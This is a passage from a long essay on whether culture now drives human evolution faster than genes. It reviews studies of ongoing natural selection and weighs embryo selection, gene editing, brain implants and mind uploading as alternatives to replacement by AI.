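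The preprint lists ten examples of preemption, and in nine of them culture created the problem. Artificial light disturbs sleep, so people use blinds and sleeping drugs. Machines do the heavy work, so people take up sport to stay healthy. Dental care preserves teeth that people would once have lost, leaving less room for wisdom teeth, which dentists then remove. These examples support the claim that culture changes people faster than genes do, because people's lives changed before their bodies could adapt. They give weaker support to the view that biology no longer matters, because each problem comes from a body that has stayed much the same.

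### Caesarean section

Childbirth is the clearest example of how such a fix affects genes. Larger newborns tend to survive better, until they are too large to fit through the mother's pelvis. The biologist Philipp Mitteroecker and colleagues compare this to a cliff edge, because the advantage of size increases gradually and then suddenly disappears. Before surgery was safe, an obstructed birth often killed the mother, the child or both, so selection kept removing some of the genetic variants that contribute to a narrow pelvis or a large baby.

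A caesarean saves both mother and baby. In the equation, it reduces S but doesn't change h². The shape of the pelvis is as heritable as before, but women with a narrow one now have as many children as other women, or nearly as many. Their daughters inherit the tendency and are somewhat more likely to need a caesarean. Waring and Wood expect a ratchet, in which medicine lets such variants accumulate and the variants make people more dependent on medicine. If a war closed the hospitals of a country that had relied on caesareans for many generations, more women would die in childbirth than if their ancestors had never had them.

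So far the effect is probably small. Caesareans became reasonably safe only in the twentieth century, and four or five generations are too few for a large genetic change. The preprint states without qualification that the operation has relaxed selection, but in their 2021 review Waring and Wood write that it has done so "marginally" and has "slightly" increased a daughter's chance of needing one. About one in three births in the United States is by caesarean, but this figure mostly reflects how hospitals manage births rather than how many women could not give birth without surgery.

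Selection had been acting on childbirth for as long as human babies have had large heads, so the caesarean interrupted it rather than preempting it. That interruption started a genetic change of its own.

### Two measures of the transition

Waring and Wood propose two indices to show how far culture has taken over. Each runs from 0 to 1.

The first is the share of trait variation due to culture, out of the variation due to culture and genes together:

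T_P = (variation due to culture) / (variation due to culture + variation due to genes)

If culture accounts for 30 per cent of the differences among people in some trait and genes for 20 per cent, the index is 0.6. The index leaves out the remaining half, which comes from other causes such as accidents and illness.

The second is the share of fitness variation due to group membership:

T_ω = (variation in fitness between groups) / (total variation in fitness)

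Suppose women in one country have two children on average and women in another country of the same size have four. The variance between the countries is 1. If the variance within each country is 3, the total is 4 and the index is 0.25.

Waring and Wood expect both indices to be close to 0 in the first stage, rise sharply in the second and approach 1 in the third. They estimate that humans have recently entered the third stage, but call the transition "far from complete" and write that genes still have an overwhelmingly large role in shaping human traits. Their 2021 review also places humanity far from any endpoint. Neither work reports a value for either index, so these are judgements based on examples. *Developing a Research Agenda on the Human Evolutionary Transition*, a 2026 project description from the Austrian research institute KLI, still lists developing formal models and empirical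 tests among Waring's aims.

The preprint suggests that falling birth rates may be the strongest evidence for the theory, because people appear to be putting cultural success ahead of having children. But a fall in the average number of children doesn't show that selection has weakened, since selection depends on some people having more children than others. Birth rates may also be falling for other reasons, some of which the preprint describes, such as parents' wish to pass on wealth.

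Even with good data, the indices probably would not measure importance. If every child in a country learns to read equally well, culture explains none of the differences in reading, although nobody could read without it. If all countries adopted equally good health care and birth rates converged, the second index would fall towards zero, even though people everywhere would still depend on hospitals. Genes are easy to underrate in the same way. Almost everyone has genes for building two legs, so differences in the number of legs come mostly from accidents.

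Variation is also hard to divide between causes that interact. A child who finds reading easy may read more and receive more encouragement, making it unclear how much of her skill to credit to genes. The preprint has a separate version of the first index for such cases. *Not by Selection Alone*, a review of research on genes and culture, treats it as widely accepted that traits such as language and cooperation come from many interacting causes. A single ratio will hide much of this interaction, but researchers could still learn something by following the ratio over time in one population.

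*Culture is reducing genetic heritability and superseding genetic adaptation* (Waring, Wood and Xue, 2022) suggests that culture's influence on heritability could help to test the theory. It might, but heritability can fall simply because customs have become more varied, as the hair dye example showed.

### Is culture inherited in the right way?

The breeder's equation was designed for animals with two parents, whose offspring resemble them in a predictable way. It treats selection as the only cause of change, but culture also changes through invention and the way people learn. A cook may combine three recipes, leave out an ingredient she dislikes and improve the dish again ten years later. It is hard to say which recipe is the parent, or when one generation ends and the next begins. The average quality of cooking in her town could also rise without selection among cooks, if all of them improved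 with practice.

Lewens (2024) argues in *Cultural Selection* that selection among learned items is not necessary to explain why cultural practices become well adapted, and that the way culture reproduces creates problems for highly formal models. Lewens also stresses human agency, which the equation leaves out. By contrast, Fogarty and Otto (2024) hold in *Signatures of selection with cultural interference* that culture is best described as its own system of inheritance, not merely as part of the human environment.

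Both views can be right, since something can be inherited without following the breeder's equation. Waring and Wood offer the equation only as a heuristic. Its faults do little to weaken the claim that culture changes faster than genes, because deliberate invention gives culture another way to change quickly. But they do make a figure such as "50 times faster" only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

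### Do societies reproduce?

Waring and Wood also make a more ambitious claim, that humans are going through an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Single cells did this when they formed animals and plants. In humans, the larger unit would be the cultural group. If the transition ever finished, our descendants might be societal "superorganisms" that evolve mainly through cultural change, according to the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*. Under this theory, such groups could succeed the human individual even without AI.

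People share culture, so a group needs to invent something only once and can then teach it to everyone. This often lets groups solve problems with less effort than individuals. Organised groups can also spread even when this harms their members. The first farmers were less healthy than the people before them, but agricultural states were well armed and took over most of the world. On this argument, culture favours traits that help groups, and stronger groups in turn develop more culture.

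The evolutionary biologist Stephen Stearns thinks the human transition may have stalled, because migration keeps mixing the genes of different groups and trade makes the groups depend on one another. Eörs Szathmáry, who helped to develop the theory of major transitions, wrote that human groups are too short-lived for such a transition "in a purely biological sense". Waring and Wood reply that cultural groups can compete even while their members' genes mix. They cite the Kuba kingdom in central Africa, where a new state brought separate peoples together and genetic mixing increased. Szathmáry's claim is limited to biology, so it is compatible with this reply, and he has since published a paper with them (Waring, Wood and Szathmáry, 2024).

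The reply answers the objection about genes, but groups also have to reproduce. Rainey, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, says that in a transition in individuality, the parts come to share a reproductive fate. The cells of a body share one because a liver cell cannot leave and reproduce elsewhere. But a person can emigrate, and when a state collapses, most of its citizens usually survive and go on having children. People also belong to several groups at once, such as a nation, a firm and a church, and these rarely grow or fail together. Nejad Kourki (2025) argues in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* that societies typically lack the core conditions for such a transition and that applying the framework to them is a mistake.

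*Did Human Culture Emerge in a Cultural Evolutionary Transition in Individuality?* (2021) makes the strongest opposing case, which is about the distant past. It proposes that early communities which grew and divided carried sets of traditions that became a kind of cultural organism. A community that splits in two and passes its customs to both halves somewhat resembles a parent. Modern states seldom do this, so the proposal gives little support to the idea that they are becoming organisms. Culture can change people faster than genes do whether or not societies reproduce.

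### Does speed make genes irrelevant?

In the University of Maine's announcement, Waring asks whether your genes or the country where you live matters more for your life. The answer depends on whom we compare, and comparing how fast culture and genes change cannot settle it. Country is a good answer when comparing an average person in Norway with an average person in Chad, but it explains none of the differences between two sisters who grew up in the same Norwegian house. Genes are the reason a chimpanzee raised in Norway would not learn Norwegian.

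Genes can also matter because they change slowly. People still need sleep, exercise and company, and any technology that ignores these needs will cause trouble. Rapid cultural change can even create new selection on genes, as farming did. Fogarty and Otto's models show that cultural traits can alter how efficiently selection acts on genes, but how much selection remains today has to be measured. Waring and Wood's review describes individual genetic inheritance as "increasingly irrelevant", which is hard to reconcile with their preprint's statement that genes still largely shape human traits. They speculate that genes will eventually become secondary structures that hold the blueprints for the human body while culture governs them. Even then, genes would matter a great deal to people, who would still live in the bodies that genes help build.

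*Did Down‐Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene‐Culture Coevolution?* argues that learned behaviour took over from weakened instincts and that, if so, the balance must keep moving "inexorably" from genes to culture. Waring and Wood are more careful and write that nothing about human evolution is inevitable. A society that lost its hospitals and schools would lose much of its cultural inheritance within a generation or two, while its genes would change very little.

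### What AI adds

AI could shift every term of the equation further in culture's favour. A company can change a program once and send exact copies to all its users the same day, which shortens generation time and removes copying errors. It can also test thousands of versions and keep the best, which strengthens selection. Nautilus reports that Waring and Wood already see digital culture as strengthening culture's ability to correct itself. Mistakes would also spread faster, because the equation doesn't account for whether a change is good for anyone.

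Some human limits would remain. A medical student with an excellent AI tutor still needs time to learn, and doctors who want to know whether a drug prevents dementia may have to wait years to see whether patients develop it. AI may therefore speed up the invention of new treatments much more than it speeds up changes in people's bodies and habits.

AI also doesn't fix the main weakness of the argument. Culture was outpacing genes long before computers, through spectacles and safe surgery, yet people still needed their genes. They would need their genes just as much if the ratio in the illustrative example rose from 50 to 5,000. AI would make a more fundamental difference if machines could sustain culture without people, as Moravec expected, but the speed of cultural change is not evidence that they can.

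## Has natural selection on humans stopped?

In September 2013 the naturalist and broadcaster David Attenborough told the Radio Times that humans had stopped evolving. "We are the only species to have put a halt to natural selection," he said, dating the halt to when people became able to rear 95 to 99 per cent of their babies. *Sir David Attenborough sounds population warning* (Noah, 2013) reports that he did not find this depressing, because he thought human evolution had become cultural and was now extraordinarily fast.

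Attenborough's argument is based on deaths and leaves out births. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, answer that early death is only one cause of differences in reproduction. Suppose that no child dies, and that one variant of a gene makes up 10 per cent of all copies of that gene. If carriers of the variant have larger families, so that each copy of it leaves 5 per cent more copies in the next generation than a copy of any other variant, its share will reach about 15 per cent after ten generations.

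Attenborough is partly right, since modern medicine, including the caesarean, has weakened some kinds of selection. But Stulp and colleagues point out that it may also have strengthened the response to others. When everybody has vaccines and enough to eat, people's surroundings differ less, so genes account for a larger share of the remaining differences between them. This means that heritability rises, and by the breeder's equation a population then responds faster to the same selection.

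Jones avoids Attenborough's mistake because he holds that differences in reproduction have more or less disappeared too. Researchers can test this claim against DNA and family records.

### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Some evolutionary psychologists date the decline of selection much earlier, to the beginning of farming, because they think culture has since changed too fast for genes to keep up. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of this idea so far. It uses DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, who lived over a span of 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people from the same region.

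The main difficulty in such work is migration, because a variant can become common either by helping its carriers or by arriving with people who already had it. The team therefore used each person's genetic similarity to the others in the study to predict how common a variant should have been in that person's population, then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. If a variant kept rising or falling by more than ancestry could explain, they took this as evidence of directional selection, which pushes a variant's frequency one way.

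They found 479 separate places in the genome where the probability of such selection was above 99 per cent. Of these, 410 lay outside HLA, a dense cluster of immune genes. No single earlier study of ancient DNA from the region had reported more than 21. With a looser threshold, at which about half the results should be false alarms, they found 7,689 places outside HLA, so they estimate that more than 3,800 are real. The exact number is uncertain because people inherit neighbouring variants together, which makes it hard to tell one case of selection from two.

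Any such list warrants some caution. Earlier studies had identified 38 places outside HLA, but 20 failed the new test, mostly because those studies had not fully allowed for population mixing. Akbari and colleagues tested their own method on simulated populations and found that neither migration nor chance produced the pattern they saw in the real data.

Selection sometimes favoured variants that raise the risk of disease. One variant rose in frequency from almost nothing to about 20 per cent in the past 4,000 years, although people with two copies are 19 times as susceptible to coeliac disease. It may have protected its carriers against an infection. Another variant, which makes people with two copies very vulnerable to tuberculosis, rose from almost nothing to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago and then fell to about 3 per cent. Its frequency probably rose and fell because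 different diseases were common at different times.

Natural selection on humans may have become stronger when people began to farm, live in larger groups and keep animals. The title of the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* states this acceleration as fact, but in the paper it is one of two possible explanations for a puzzle, and both could be true. If equally strong and steady selection had acted on as many variants tens of thousands of years ago, many of them should by now be universal in some populations and absent from others. Geneticists know of only a handful like that. One explanation is that selection often changes direction, as it did with the tuberculosis variant. The other is that selection became stronger with farming. In support of the second, the team found that selection on traits related to immunity,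 the heart and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than before it.

Either way, fast cultural change did not stop natural selection. But directional selection accounted for only about 2 per cent of the changes in how common genetic variants were. Most of the rest came from chance, migration and other kinds of selection, so the population would have kept evolving without directional selection.

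These results don't refute Attenborough, who was talking about the past century or so. The team looked for changes in selection over periods of 2,000 years, which are far too long to show what happened once nearly all babies survived. Testing his claim requires evidence from people born recently.

### Family size in Iceland and Britain

Much of this evidence uses polygenic scores, which predict part of a trait by adding up the estimated effects of the many genetic variants a person carries. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated a score for education from about 620,000 places in the genome. It predicted only 3.74 per cent of the variation in Icelanders' schooling.

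They compared the score with the family records of 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and those who had children had their first 0.59 years later. The pattern was similar but weaker in men. Almost all of the difference in family size came from early births. When the researchers left out children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, women with high and low scores had the same number of children on average.

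They then worked out how fast the average score should fall:

β = b / (ac) − d × ln(a/2) / c²

- β is the change in the average score per year, in standard deviations.
- a is the average number of children.
- b is the difference in the number of children for each standard deviation of the score.
- c is the average age at which people have their children, in years.
- d is the difference in that age for each standard deviation of the score.

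For women, a is 2.84, b is −0.084, c is 27.5 and d is 0.46, which gives a rate of −0.00129 standard deviations per year. The rate for men is −0.00079. Children get half their genes from each parent, so the overall rate is the average of the two, −0.00104 per year, or about −0.0104 standard deviations per decade.

The first part of the formula measures the effect of having fewer children, and the second measures the effect of having them later. Late births are a disadvantage in a growing population, because children born earlier start families sooner. If couples have two children on average, ln(a/2) is zero and the timing of births makes no difference in itself. If the average is below two, ln(a/2) is negative and late births are a slight advantage. So the same habits could have a different genetic effect in a country whose population is shrinking than in one whose population is growing.

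Kong and colleagues also tested the prediction directly by comparing the scores of 129,808 Icelanders born in different years. Across the whole sample, the average fell by 0.018 standard deviations per decade, faster than predicted. But people with high scores tend to live longer, so the oldest people in the sample had higher scores than their generation as a whole, which exaggerated the fall. Among those born from 1940 onwards, for whom this matters much less, the average fell by 0.012 per decade, close to the prediction. They took 0.010 as a reasonable estimate for the whole period. This is direct evidence that a modern population with very low child mortality has evolved within living memory.

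Icelandic men with higher polygenic scores for education had fewer children, but men with more schooling did not, so a study of schooling alone would have missed part of this selection.

Britain shows a similar pattern across many more traits. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 people of European descent in UK Biobank, a large medical database of volunteers. For the 348,595 who were old enough to have more or less completed their families, they compared each score with the person's number of children relative to the average for their birth year. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that 23 of the 33 scores were related to family size. People whose scores predicted higher earnings, more education or better health tended to have fewer children.

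The volunteers were not typical of the country, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the effects grew by an average of 48 per cent. The effects were strongest among people with low incomes, little education or no partner at home, and they reversed among women who had their first child later. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this with an economic theory. A higher wage makes children easier to afford, but it means losing more pay for time away from work. The lost pay matters more to people on low incomes, while for better-paid people the two influences roughly cancel out.

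There is little sign that small families make up for their size by having more grandchildren. In the British data, people with more siblings had slightly more children themselves. Stulp and colleagues also describe a Swedish study in which people who limited the size of their families had fewer descendants in the long run.

The finding about education is less certain than the finding that selection continues. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* (Mikhailova, 2023) reports that the largest genetic study of family size, with 785,604 people of European descent, found no selection against education. That study searched for single variants with detectable effects, whereas a polygenic score adds up many effects too small to detect individually, so the results may be compatible. The study also found that selection on genes for processing dietary fats has continued for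 several thousand years, which is hard to reconcile with a recent halt in selection.

### Later births in Estonia

Selection can favour one behaviour while people increasingly do the opposite. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, used the national population register to study Estonians born between 1925 and 1977. Across these birth years, those who became parents early had more children. Among women with only primary education, those who had their first child one standard deviation earlier than average had about 30 per cent more children, measured against the average for their birth year. Among women with higher education, the figure was about 14 per cent.

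Even so, Estonians born after 1965 began to have children later. Women with higher education who were born in 1966 had their first child at 24.4 on average, and those born in 1977 at 27.4. Genes could not have changed nearly enough in eleven years to explain this. Under Soviet rule, a couple with a baby had a better chance of getting a flat, which gave people a reason to start early. That reason disappeared with the Soviet system, just as education began to bring much higher pay.

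Before 1965, by contrast, each generation of women started having children a little earlier than the last. Selection favoured this change, but it was also too fast to be mainly genetic. The direction of a trend is therefore weak evidence of whether selection caused it.

Selection on education ran in opposite directions in men and women. Women with primary education had 2.14 children on average, and those with higher education had 1.74. Men with primary education had 1.64, and those with higher education had 1.98. The difference among men may be exaggerated, because the register misses some fathers, and Meitern and Hõrak suspect that most of them were poorly educated. The researchers also had no DNA data, so they could measure selection on behaviour but not whether the population's genes had changed.

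### What polygenic scores leave uncertain

A genetic score for education can reflect a child's home as well as the child's own genes for learning. Parents provide both, so a variant that makes parents keep more books may predict a child's results even if it does nothing in the child. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* tests this with 1,095 sets of mother, father and child. Children whose education score was one standard deviation higher did 0.34 standard deviations better at school at age 16. When the researchers took the parents' scores into account, the figure fell by about a third, to 0.22.

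How well a genetic score predicts an outcome also depends on the society people live in. *Genetic associations with education have increased and are patterned by socioeconomic context* compares British people born in 1946, 1958 and 1970. The share with a degree rose from 9 to 31 per cent, and genetic scores became better at predicting how long people stayed in education. Schools and universities changed far more in those 24 years than the population's genes could have.

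Migration can also produce false results. Akbari and colleagues found an apparently overwhelming trend over time in scores for height, but it disappeared when they corrected for ancestry.

These problems cast more doubt on how to interpret selection than on whether it exists. A variant becomes more common if its carriers have more children, whether it acts through their biology or just happens to be frequent in families that start having children early. So researchers can be fairly confident that variants linked to education are becoming rarer in Iceland, but much less confident about what those variants do.

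None of this supports ranking populations. Most genetic studies use people of European descent, and the genetic scores based on them are less accurate for other people. A difference in average scores between two groups may reflect their histories of migration, their living conditions or the way researchers built the score. The ancient DNA study followed changes within one region and did not compare it with others. Its scores for intelligence tests and years of schooling rose over the past 10,000 years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago, but nobody in the region could read for most of that time. The researchers do not know which trait selection acted on, and many of the same variants affect body fat and the risk of diabetes.

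### Fifty years and five hundred

The table shows how much change the measured rates would produce over two periods if each rate stayed constant. SD stands for standard deviation, and a generation is 28 years.

| What changes | Source of the rate | After 50 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical selected variant that starts at 13% | Akbari and colleagues | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| Score for schooling, average over the past 10,000 years | Akbari and colleagues | +0.003 SD | +0.03 SD |
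| Score for education, Iceland | Kong and colleagues | −0.05 SD | −0.5 SD |
| All genetic influences on education, Iceland (extrapolated) | Kong and colleagues | −0.14 SD | −1.4 SD |
| The British scores that changed steadily | Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui | about 0.08 SD | about 0.8 SD |

A fall of 0.05 standard deviations is tiny. Someone with an average score after 50 years would score higher than 48 per cent of the original population, instead of 50 per cent. After 500 years at the same rate, that would fall to 31 per cent.

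The extrapolated row is larger because the Icelandic score captures only some of the relevant variants. Kong and colleagues assume that the missing variants affect family size in the same way and that genes explain 30 per cent of the variation in education. On those assumptions, they estimate that genetic change lowers average IQ by 0.3 points per decade, or 1.5 points in 50 years. But measured IQ rose by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978, ten times as fast, probably because people's surroundings improved. The British rates are less certain, because emigration or the choice of volunteers could also have changed the average scores.

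The 500-year figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. If the Icelandic rate had lasted for 10,000 years, the score would have fallen by ten standard deviations, but a similar score in the ancient DNA rose by about 0.6. The present trend must therefore be recent or have often reversed. It depends on when educated people have children, which could change again within a generation. Kong and colleagues suggest that the trend may be temporary, but that its effect could be profound if it lasted for many centuries.

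Fifty years is less than two generations, and no plausible error in these estimates would make selection a major cause of change in people over that time. If AI transforms human life within the next few decades, the people affected will have almost the same genes as those alive now. The table's figures apply only if parents leave their children's genes to chance. Parents who select embryos could change the genes of their own descendants much more in a single generation.

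## Could people redesign themselves instead of being replaced?

Transhumanists propose that our successors could be our own changed descendants, or even ourselves, rather than AI. Parents could choose or edit their children's genes, and adults could connect their brains to computers or move their minds into them. Whether any of this would prevent AI from taking over depends largely on how soon it works and how much it changes people.

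### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and transfer an embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, a laboratory can read the DNA in a few cells from each embryo and calculate polygenic scores, and the parents can then pick the embryo with the highest score for some trait. They can choose only among the combinations of their own genes that chance has produced, because nobody alters the embryos' genes.

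The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = σ × r × 0.71 × m

- σ is the trait's standard deviation in the population, which is 15 points for IQ.
- r is the score's accuracy, meaning its correlation with the trait. Its square is the share of variance that the score explains.
- 0.71 is the square root of one half. Siblings have the same parents, so the variance of scores among them is only half the variance in the population.
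- m is the expected maximum of n draws, or how many standard deviations above average the best of n embryos will typically be. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

If a score explains 5 per cent of the variance in IQ, r is the square root of 0.05, or 0.224. With five embryos, the gain is 15 × 0.224 × 0.71 × 1.16, which is about 2.8 points.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues got nearly the same answer from simulated embryos in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). They paired the genomes of real people into imaginary couples, simulated their offspring and gave each one a genetic score for IQ. The score explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ, and choosing the highest-scoring embryo gained about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten.

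The table applies the formula to more accurate scores and other numbers of embryos.

| Embryos | Expected maximum (m) | Score explains 5% | Score explains 14% | Score explains 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points | 2.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 points | 4.6 points | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 points | 6.1 points | 7.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 points | 12.9 points | 15.0 points |

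A typical IVF cycle produces about five viable embryos. Some companies hope to produce many more by growing eggs from other cells. City News Service's *Super babies?* describes one of them, Conception, a company backed by Sam Altman that is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs. But a hundred times as many embryos would only about double the gain from selection, so improving the genetic scores used to choose among them matters more.

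### What the companies claim

In September 2026 the American start-up Nucleus Genomics announced a model that it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who don't select get a random embryo, so the gain from selection should be measured against an average one. The company's own white paper puts that gain at about 7 points with ten embryos, or about 5 with five. These figures match the last column of the table, because Nucleus reports that its score explains about 19 per cent of the variance in ability between siblings.

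*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an independent critique, puts the ceiling for scores of this kind at 14 per cent, which would mean a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos. Nucleus's percentage is on a different scale, because the company checked its score against a brief reasoning test and then adjusted for the test's unreliability to estimate how well the score predicts underlying ability. If the test's reliability is about 0.6, the unadjusted figure would be roughly 11 per cent, which is below the ceiling. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, since parents care about ability rather than one test result, but any error in the estimated reliability carries over into the promised gain.

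In *Embryo selection*, Gwern gave an older estimate of up to 9 IQ points gained by selecting from ten embryos. He assumed that common genetic variants explain a third of the variance in intelligence, a figure taken from studies of unrelated people. Such studies can pick up differences between families, which don't help in choosing between sibling embryos. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* notes that these family effects are strongest for cognitive and educational traits.

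So recent scores probably do offer more than the 2.5 points of 2019, but choosing the top-scoring embryo guarantees very little. Karavani and colleagues consider average parents who choose from ten embryos using a score that explains 15 per cent of the variance. The child's expected IQ is 106, but 95 per cent of such children should fall between 88 and 125, and about one in four would be below the population average. Among real families with about ten grown children each, the child with the top score for height was the tallest in only a quarter, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

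In September 2026, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify the smartest embryo, and the company said it would appeal. ASRM (2026), the professional body for American fertility doctors, does not recommend polygenic screening for clinical use, even to avoid disease, and considers selecting for traits such as intelligence to be outside reproductive medicine.

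Selecting embryos against disease can look much more powerful than selecting for IQ, partly because doctors define some diseases by a cutoff. In one simulation in *Science fictions*, choosing among ten embryos cut the risk of a body mass index above 40 by nearly 45 per cent. But in families above that cutoff, it lowered the index by only about one point, from 41 to 40. A child just below the cutoff would have almost the same health problems as one just above it. For a disease such as cancer, which a person either has or doesn't have, a similar shift could make a real difference.

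Parents who select for several traits at once will gain less on each. They may also select for something they don't want. Carmi Lab notes that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to anorexia and autism.

Embryo selection is still fast compared with natural selection. The rough Icelandic estimate is that genetic change lowers average IQ by about 0.8 points per generation. If choosing among five embryos raises a child's IQ by 5 points, doing so for about one child in six would offset that decline. But City News Service puts the cost of a full cycle at $50,000 to $200,000 and the number of children born after such screening at only hundreds worldwide in 2025, so for now the effect on the population is far too small to detect.

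### Editing embryos

Editing could give a child variants that neither parent has. In the best-known method, CRISPR, a guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell's repair of the cut changes the sequence. If this happens while the embryo is a single cell, every later cell can inherit the change, including the eggs or sperm that pass it to the next generation, which is why biologists call it germline editing.

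In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. He had altered a single gene, and even then he did not reproduce the natural variant known to protect people. The twins also appeared to have different edits in different cells, a common problem called mosaicism. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Laboratory research on embryos has continued, and Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that scientists have edited human embryos at the single-cell stage.

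Many countries allow some laboratory research but forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited such pregnancies, five of them with exceptions. The US Congress has used spending laws since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start one.

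Traits shaped by many genes would be hard to edit even if the law allowed it. If each helpful variant added 0.2 IQ points per copy, an editor would have to change 25 copies correctly to gain 5 points, without damaging anything else. The editor would also need to know which variants cause the effect. Embryo selection can rely on a variant that is usually inherited with the one that affects the trait, but editing that variant would not change the trait. Many variants also affect several traits, and some side effects might take decades to appear.

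Peter Visscher and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2025 that editing a fairly small number of variants could greatly reduce the risk of some common diseases. Their model assumes that editing is safe and that the variants causing these diseases are known. If both assumptions held, editing could achieve much more in one generation than embryo selection, though the edited embryos would still take a generation to grow up.

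### Connecting brains to computers

A brain–computer interface is a device that reads or stimulates brain activity. In most current trials, electrodes record signals from the area that controls movement, and software learns which signals go with which intended movements or sounds. Adults can have the device fitted, so its effects don't have to wait for a child to grow up, and engineers can improve the software afterwards.

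Brain implants have produced impressive medical results. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, described a man with motor neurone disease whose speech had become very hard to understand. They placed 256 electrodes in his brain, and software with a vocabulary of 125,000 words turned his attempts to speak into text with about 97 per cent accuracy. Neuralink's first volunteer, who was paralysed below the shoulders, learned to move a computer cursor by thought and used it to play chess.

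Both men regained an ability they had lost to illness or injury. The man in the Davis trial communicated at about 32 words a minute, whereas ordinary conversation is around 160. Neither trial was designed to make a healthy person cleverer, so the idea that such devices will lead to a merger with AI is a projection.

The speed of human thought may also limit merging with AI, and better electrodes may not change that. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube. If thought itself is the slow part, a faster connection will not help much. Supporters of merging can answer that a future device might do part of the thinking instead of only carrying messages. That would require a far deeper understanding of the brain than decoding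 a patient's attempts to speak does.

### Would an upload be the same person?

Uploading means copying the structure of a brain in enough detail to run it as a program. Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded. According to The Nation, he has signed up with a company called Nectome to have this done. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much that matters, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience.

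Even a perfect simulation of a person would raise the question of whether it was the same person. The best argument that an uploaded person survives relies on gradual replacement, and Moravec gave a version of it in *Mind Children*. If surgeons replaced one of your neurons with a tiny device that responded to every signal exactly as the neuron did, you would hardly cease to exist. They could then replace the others one by one over years, while you worked, argued and remembered your childhood as before. No single replacement would seem to kill you, so you would apparently still be there when the last neuron was gone. Your mind would then run on hardware, and you could move it to a better machine.

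Small steps can add up to a large change. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but eventually there is no heap. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that consciousness is unlikely to fade in this way. If it did fade as the devices took over, at some stage you would have only faint experiences but sincerely insist that they were vivid. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own mind. This is a good reason to doubt that consciousness would fade, but it is not a proof, and someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue will accept that a person could be this wrong.

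The objection from copying is harder to answer. An upload is a program, so a laboratory could run two copies of yours at once. Each would remember your life and believe that it was you. They can't both be you, because they are two people who will soon have different experiences, and neither has a better claim than the other. Having your memories and character therefore can't be enough to make something you. The point is even clearer if the scan leaves your brain intact, since few people would agree to die because a copy of them was running.

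The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that identity matters less than we think. He thought we should care that someone in the future continues our memories, intentions and character, even if there are two such people and logic forbids us to call them both "me". A person who agrees may be content with an upload. But for those who want to survive in the ordinary sense, the argument from gradual replacement only supports replacing a living brain piece by piece. It doesn't support a company's plan to preserve a dead brain in the hope of scanning it later, because the scan would be used to make a copy.

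In *Humanity's End* (2010), the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar treats uploading as a bet. He argues that if a computer can't be conscious, a person who uploads dies. If it can, the upload gains only the difference between its new life and the life of a healthy, moderately enhanced human. Uploading is therefore a poor bet for anyone with many good years ahead, though a better one for someone about to die anyway.

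### Can enhancement keep pace with AI?

A human generation lasts about 28 years. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, an average of about two and a half years apart. At that rate, roughly eleven generations of AI models appear for every human generation. A child whose parents chose the best of five embryos in 2026 might finish a doctorate in the early 2050s, with an IQ perhaps 5 points higher than a random choice of embryo would have produced on average. No plausible improvement in embryo selection would make up for that difference in speed, and children from edited embryos would take just as long to grow up.

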